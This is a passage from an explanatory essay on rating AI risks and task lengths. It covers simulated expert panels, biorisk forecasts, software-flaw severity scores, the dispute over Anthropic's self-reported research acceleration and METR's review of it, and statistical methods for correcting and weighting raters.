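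These are good results, but the known answers were benchmark scores rather than harms. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 within the task types of one benchmark and below zero on the other two. Most of the improvement from restoring the names came from identifying the agents. The panels were therefore good at combining a table of scores with general knowledge about AI models, which is different from knowing how many criminals would take up ransomware.

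The simulated experts' plausible ranges were less reliable than their best guesses, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. A risk model that did so could make the final risk estimate look much more certain than it is.

They also reran both human studies with simulated panels. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points and were generally higher. On the ransomware scenario, both models' probabilities were again close to the human panel's. But for the more capable imagined models, Claude Opus 4.1 estimated larger increases in the numbers of attackers and attempts than people did. In the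 original study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to give lower quantities than people did, so an evaluator can't correct simulated panels by raising all their quantities.

One disagreement turned out to be about wording. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000. Once Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every capability level. They could find and fix this in a rerun, whereas getting nine specialists back together might take months.

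Giving a model different roles adds little variety to its ratings. On the ransomware scenario, ratings from the same model in different roles differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. Ratings from different models in the same role differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. For a second opinion, it is therefore better to add a second model than a sixth role.

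### When virologists would meet their match

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records. It asked them a risk question that included a part with a checkable answer. One topic was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

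The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on the test. Most experts thought models wouldn't do so until after 2030. But in 2025, the institute made the comparison with SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped create the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the team.

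Most of the experts were therefore wrong by at least five years. They knew a lot about laboratory work, but predicting the date also required knowing how fast AI was improving. This is a good reason to measure a capability directly instead of relying on specialists' predictions of when it will arrive.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the yearly risk had already risen fivefold, but the result doesn't show that 1.5% is too high or too low. An expert who learned that a model had passed so early might decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought, much as Group B thought about hacking puzzles. Others might keep their risk rating and conclude that safeguards were overdue.

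### Severity scores for software flaws

Software companies often publish severity scores for security flaws in their own products, and a central team at the US National Vulnerability Database, run by a government standards agency, has also scored many of the same flaws. Both use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which calculates a severity from 0 to 10 based on questions such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, needs a password, or could read private data.

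The security company VulnCheck reported in 2023 that about 25,000 flaws in the database had scores from both sources, and that the two scores differed for 56% of them. People using the same formula can reach different scores because they still have to judge what an attacker could do.

A flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows what a central rater can miss. If a user told curl to wait an absurdly long time before retrying a download, it might wait less time. The database's analysts scored this 9.8, near the top of the scale. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected in 2023 that it was an ordinary bug, not a security problem, and they later cut the score to 3.3. The analysts work from public information and assume the worst where details are missing, so a vague description can lead to a very high score.

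People close to the software can also rate flaws too low. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2022) found that initial reports often omitted or underestimated a flaw's severity, and that these flaws then got lower priority. A company may prefer a low score because a critical flaw is bad publicity, but we can't tell from a difference between two scores whether self-interest or better knowledge caused it.

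Individual scorers aren't very consistent either. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues (2023) had 59 CVSS users rescore flaws from an earlier survey, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings the second time. So some of the disagreement between companies and the database is probably noise that would appear even if one person did both ratings.

Unlike most AI risk ratings, severity scores for software vulnerabilities can be compared with what attackers do. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, found that fixing flaws just because they had high scores was no better than choosing at random. Whether working attack code was for sale on the black market was a much better guide. The scores measure how bad an attack would be rather than how likely it is, so treating them as risk ratings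 can mislead.

### Anthropic's rating of its own research

A company that rates the danger of its own models may have to pay for safeguards or slow down if the rating is high. It also knows things about those models that nobody else does. Both points matter in a dispute over how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold, so the company both defines the scale and rates itself on it.

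The public version of the report described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2", though SiliconANGLE notes that Anthropic was less confident of this than before. A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and described a true figure above two as plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

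METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In effect, METR found that the public report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic can reasonably defend its public statement because it matched the company's best guess. The central estimate was below two and, according to the private report, more likely to be too high than too low. But the statement left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how easily it could be wrong. A company that wants to avoid crossing a threshold has a reason to round down, though the wording alone can't show that this was the motive. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have given it a reason to look fast.

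Insiders at Anthropic seem to have known more than outsiders, because they had access to models that the company used only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump followed by progress at the old rate could explain the public models, but not the internal ones. He also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. An outside panel without Anthropic's data would probably have given a lower rating than the company did.

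METR got much of that data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Their estimate is for October and the August report covered models up to mid-July, so some of the difference between the two may reflect real change.

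METR's estimate rests partly on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. In the main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other modeling choices, including different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these choices fitted the data about equally well. Whether Anthropic has crossed a risk threshold can therefore depend on how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is modeled.

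Insiders' impressions of their own work were a much poorer guide. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right given how badly developers misjudged their own speed in its 2025 trial. But the figure is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra estimates that doubling progress might require researchers to work about ten times faster, because they also need computing power for experiments and because new improvements get harder to find.

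The week METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on METR's public findings and the wording of the company's policy. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

An outside reviewer can still have a conflict of interest. METR, for example, needs Anthropic's permission to see the data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. Even so, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, criticised the report for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk was very low.

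Readers can't check METR's own rating very well either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, which is a real danger if fast progress is the risk being rated. But METR concedes that the redactions leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

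## Combining raters and correcting them against timed tasks

A team can check an effort estimate, unlike most risk ratings, because it can time someone doing the task. The team can therefore divide the work among raters instead of picking one kind. Practitioners list the steps in a task and its traps, such as the recovery tool that crashes on large files. Central evaluators turn those lists into hours on one scale. Models screen suites too large for people to read, and flag tasks that need a closer look. The team then times people on a sample of tasks and uses the results to correct everyone's estimates, including its own. The evidence for this arrangement comes from tests of its parts.

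### Correcting a rater with regression

To correct a rater, the team collects their estimates for some tasks, has baseliners do the same tasks, and fits a line:

log(measured time) = a + b × log(estimate)

The number a reflects a bias that is the same at every length, and b reflects one that changes with length. For a new task, the fit gives

corrected estimate = e^a × estimate^b

Suppose a rater estimates three tasks at 1, 4 and 16 hours, and baseliners take 2, 4 and 8 hours (invented figures). Then b is 0.5 and e^a is 2, so a new estimate of 9 hours becomes 2 × √9 = 6 hours. The median ratio from reference class forecasting would leave the estimate at 9 hours, because this rater guessed too low on the short task and too high on the long one, both by a factor of two.

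Models' estimates can have the opposite pattern. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models how many seconds they would need for a task. The small model OLMo3-7B predicted 1.79 times the actual time for easy tasks but only 0.39 times for very hard ones, so lowering all its estimates would make those for very hard tasks worse. GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically overestimated by a factor of four to six, and dividing their estimates by a single ratio could partly correct this.

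If a rater gives nearly the same answer for every task, no correction will help. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict that their own runs would take about an hour and a half. Claude looked accurate because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's averaged about 18. Both experiments concern models' own running times, and models may be better or worse at estimating how long people take.

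The same kind of regression can convert models' results into hours, as *BRIDGE* did for benchmarks that lack exact human times.

Regression also reduces the exaggeration in the longest estimates. If a rater is noisy but unbiased, the slope comes out at

b = V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true log lengths and N is the variance of the rater's errors. Suppose the true log lengths have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the errors have METR's figure of 1.05. Then b is 0.67, and an estimate of four times the suite's typical length shrinks to about two and a half times.

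### Weighting raters by their past accuracy

Even after correction, each rater's estimates scatter around the measured times. If raters' errors are independent, the most accurate average weights each rater in inverse proportion to the square of their remaining log error.

Suppose that error is 0.7 for practitioners and 1.05 for the central team. These figures are invented, although the second matches what METR found for its researchers before any correction. The squares are 0.49 and 1.10, which gives weights of about 0.69 and 0.31. The combined error is

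√(0.69² × 0.49 + 0.31² × 1.10) ≈ 0.58

so 80% of combined estimates should be within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.58) ≈ 2.1 of the true length. If the practitioner says 12 hours and the central team says 5, the combined estimate is 12^0.69 × 5^0.31, or about 9 hours, with an 80% range of roughly 4 to 19.

| Method, using the invented figures | 80% within a factor of |
|---|---|
| Central team alone | 3.8 |
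| Practitioners alone | 2.4 |
| Equal weights | 2.2 |
| Weights of 0.69 and 0.31 | 2.1 |
| The same weights, given to the wrong raters | 2.6 |

Using the right weights barely improves on weighting the raters equally, and using the wrong ones is clearly worse than equal weighting. If the two raters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, even the right weights would do no better than the practitioners' ratings alone.

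When there are few timed tasks, it is easy to mistake the worse rater for the better one. With ten tasks, a measured error of 0.7 is compatible with a true error from about 0.5 to 1.3. Noise in the baselines also makes the raters look more alike. If each task had one baseline, with METR's error of 0.78, these two raters' errors would appear to be 1.05 and 1.31, and their weights would be 0.61 and 0.39.

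Economists often encounter the same problem, which they call the *forecast combination puzzle*. Simple averages keep beating weighted averages that should be better in theory. The usual explanation, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that weights can also become unreliable when conditions change, as might happen when an evaluation team moves from software to biology.

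### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's *classical model* is a more elaborate way to weight experts by performance. For each question, experts give a middle figure and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Some of the questions are for calibration, and the analysts know their answers or will soon learn them. An evaluation team could use its timed tasks as calibration questions, as long as the raters haven't seen the times.

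Each expert gets two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, is roughly the chance that someone with well-calibrated 90% ranges would miss at least as often as the expert did. If three of ten measured times fall outside the expert's ranges, that chance is 7%, but if seven do, it is about nine in a million. The second score, information, is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't do well by saying that every task takes between a minute and a year. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight.

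In the early evidence, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the weighting model's own scoring formula on the same questions that had set the weights.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, addressed the second problem by setting the weights from 80% of the calibration questions and scoring the panels on the rest. Performance-weighted panels scored better than unweighted ones in 26 of 33 newer studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies, and the weighted panels scored better in 42. Both papers still used the model's own scoring formula, and Cooke co-wrote both. But Colson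 and Cooke also cite an analysis of mostly older studies that simply checked which panel's middle estimate was closer to the truth. On questions left out of the weighting, the weighted panel's estimate was closer in 74% of predictions.

The benefit is smaller than these wins suggest for an evaluator who only wants one figure per task. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' middle figures gave errors 1.65 times as large as the classical model's, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and using them, since equal weights gave errors only about 13% larger than the classical model's (1.65 / 1.46 ≈ 1.13).

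Performance weights help most when a panel includes an expert with high statistical accuracy. When the best expert scored above 0.5 on that measure, the weighted panel's score on held-out questions was 2.1 times the unweighted panel's, compared with 1.2 times for other panels. To test whether good experts were just lucky, the researchers shuffled answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas we would expect two or three from luck alone.

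Sceptics reply that most studies have too few questions to identify the good experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten calibration questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The shortage of questions matters less for spotting a very bad rater than for choosing between two decent ones.

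Results for panels of models are similar. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) weighted models by the probabilities they had given to correct answers on a fifth of the questions in each subject. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, this raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0% for three strong models, and from 83.8% to 87.8% for a mixed group of seven. But the best model in the mixed group scored 88.0% alone, so the weights mainly stopped weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy. A team that screens tasks with models could therefore test several on its timed tasks and keep the best one.

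### Choosing which tasks to time

A team that can run only a few baselines should run them on the tasks where a wrong estimate would matter most or where it has reason to suspect the estimate is wrong. The last two columns of this invented example show how many models in a group the team expected to solve each task and how many did.

| Task | Practitioner | Central team | Models expected to succeed | Models that succeeded |
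|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 min | 25 min | 80% | 85% |
| B | 2 h | 9 h | 50% | 45% |
| C | 3 h | 3 h | 50% | 5% |
| D | 20 h | 16 h | 10% | 5% |

Timing Task A can wait. Task D is the most expensive to time, but the strongest models' time horizons depend heavily on a few long tasks. When METR left out its public tasks, almost all of the drop in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon came from the five 8-hour tasks in RE-Bench.

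For task B, the team should first ask the two raters to explain their ratings, since they may be imagining different people doing the task, or one may know about a trap. If they still disagree, at least one is badly wrong, and a baseline will probably show which.

Task C needs inspecting before anyone pays a baseliner, because the raters agree but models fail far more often than expected, which may mean that the task is broken. Krsteski and Meyer cite an OpenAI audit that found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. If the task is sound, timing it will show whether the raters missed something that also slows people down. A task that models solve much more often than expected is worth checking too, in case they have seen the answer.

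Besides timing these suspicious tasks, the team should time some tasks chosen at random from each range of lengths, and fit the regression to those. Tasks with large disagreements probably have larger errors than usual, so a correction based on them alone would misrepresent the rest of the suite.

The estimate is also worth using after the baseline comes in. If the errors are independent, combining the two, weighted by METR's error figures, would put 80% of the results within a factor of about 2.2 of the true length, compared with 2.7 for a single baseline.

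### An acceptance rule for model judges

Before relying on a model's ratings, a team needs to decide how good they have to be. Manoharan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants*, propose a rule for PayPal, which wants to send each coding request to the cheapest model that can handle it. A model judge reads the full transcript of a finished session and labels the task easy, medium or difficult. The company accepts its labels only under these conditions:

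- People label at least 300 sessions, spread across the different kinds of work, using a written rubric.
- Cohen's kappa between the human labellers is at least 0.6.
- Agreement between the judge and the people is at least 0.7.
- The company repeats the check every quarter and whenever it changes the judge model.

Checking the human labellers first is sensible, because a judge can't match labellers who disagree with each other. The last condition also matters, because a correction fitted to one model's errors may not suit its successor.

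The paper doesn't specify whether the judge's threshold of 0.7 means simple agreement. If it does, the threshold is lower than the one for people. Suppose people and the judge both label 60% of sessions easy, 25% medium and 15% difficult. They would agree on 44.5% by chance, so 70% agreement is a kappa of only 0.46, which is less than the rule requires of people. A sample of 300 sessions is enough to estimate overall agreement to within about 5 percentage points, but with 30 sessions of one kind of work the margin is about 16 points.

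The rule also tests whether the judge agrees with people, who may make the same mistakes. Manoharan and colleagues prefer objective checks, such as whether tests pass, for grading completed work. For effort estimates, an equivalent check would compare the judge's figures with measured times on tasks it did not help select. The test should also give the judge only the information it will have in real use, because predicting difficulty before a task starts is harder than grading a finished transcript.

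### Where the corrections can fail

The biggest risk is that a correction based on short tasks won't work for long ones. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) provide a small test case in *FrontierFinance*, a benchmark of 25 tasks that involve building financial models, such as a forecast of a company's accounts. A finance professional who helped design the tasks estimated how long each of the five types of task would take, and other professionals then completed two of each type.

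| Type of model | Estimated hours | Measured hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | 10–12 | 6.5 and 7.5 |
| Discounted cash flow | 8–10 | 11 and 11 |
| Leveraged buyout | 11–15 | 19 and 21 |
| Merger | 12–16 | 17 and 20 |
| Three-statement | 13–16 | 35 and 35 |

The estimates averaged 12.5 hours and the work averaged 18.3, so the practitioner underestimated the work overall, but they overestimated the quickest tasks. A regression on these ten tasks, using the midpoint of each estimated range, gives a slope of about 2.4. If the same practitioner estimated a new task at 40 hours, the regression would correct this to more than 260 hours. Multiplying the estimate by a single ratio fitted to the same data would give about 52 hours. The data don't show which is closer, because no estimate was above 16 hours.

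Some of that steep slope probably comes from the conditions under which the tasks were timed. Krumdick and colleagues explain that participants built the lender models after the buyout models, which shared much of the same logic, so practice made them faster. Participants also had to follow detailed rubrics and work without their usual plug-ins, which the practitioner's estimates may not have allowed for. In a regression, all of this counts as the rater's error.

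A team with few long baselines could fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the overall bias, which avoids the most extreme extrapolations. Using one slope for every model also worked best when METR fitted success rates. But a fixed slope does not correct the exaggeration in the longest estimates. That requires timing more long tasks, and even then the sample will leave out tasks that nobody finishes.

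Raters may also change how they estimate once they know about the correction. A practitioner who learns that the team multiplies their estimates by 1.5 may start raising them, and the team will then correct the same bias twice. The team can avoid this by keeping the correction private, or by telling raters about it and refitting it only to estimates they make afterwards.

Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Colson and Cooke note that under the classical model's scoring rule, experts get the best expected score in the long run by reporting what they believe. But this long-run result doesn't cover a handful of timed tasks, or raters who care about more than their score. A task author who earns more for longer tasks could estimate honestly on the short ones, which the team is likely to time, and exaggerate on the long ones. The team should therefore collect all the estimates before randomly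 choosing which tasks to time, and give every long task a real chance of being chosen.
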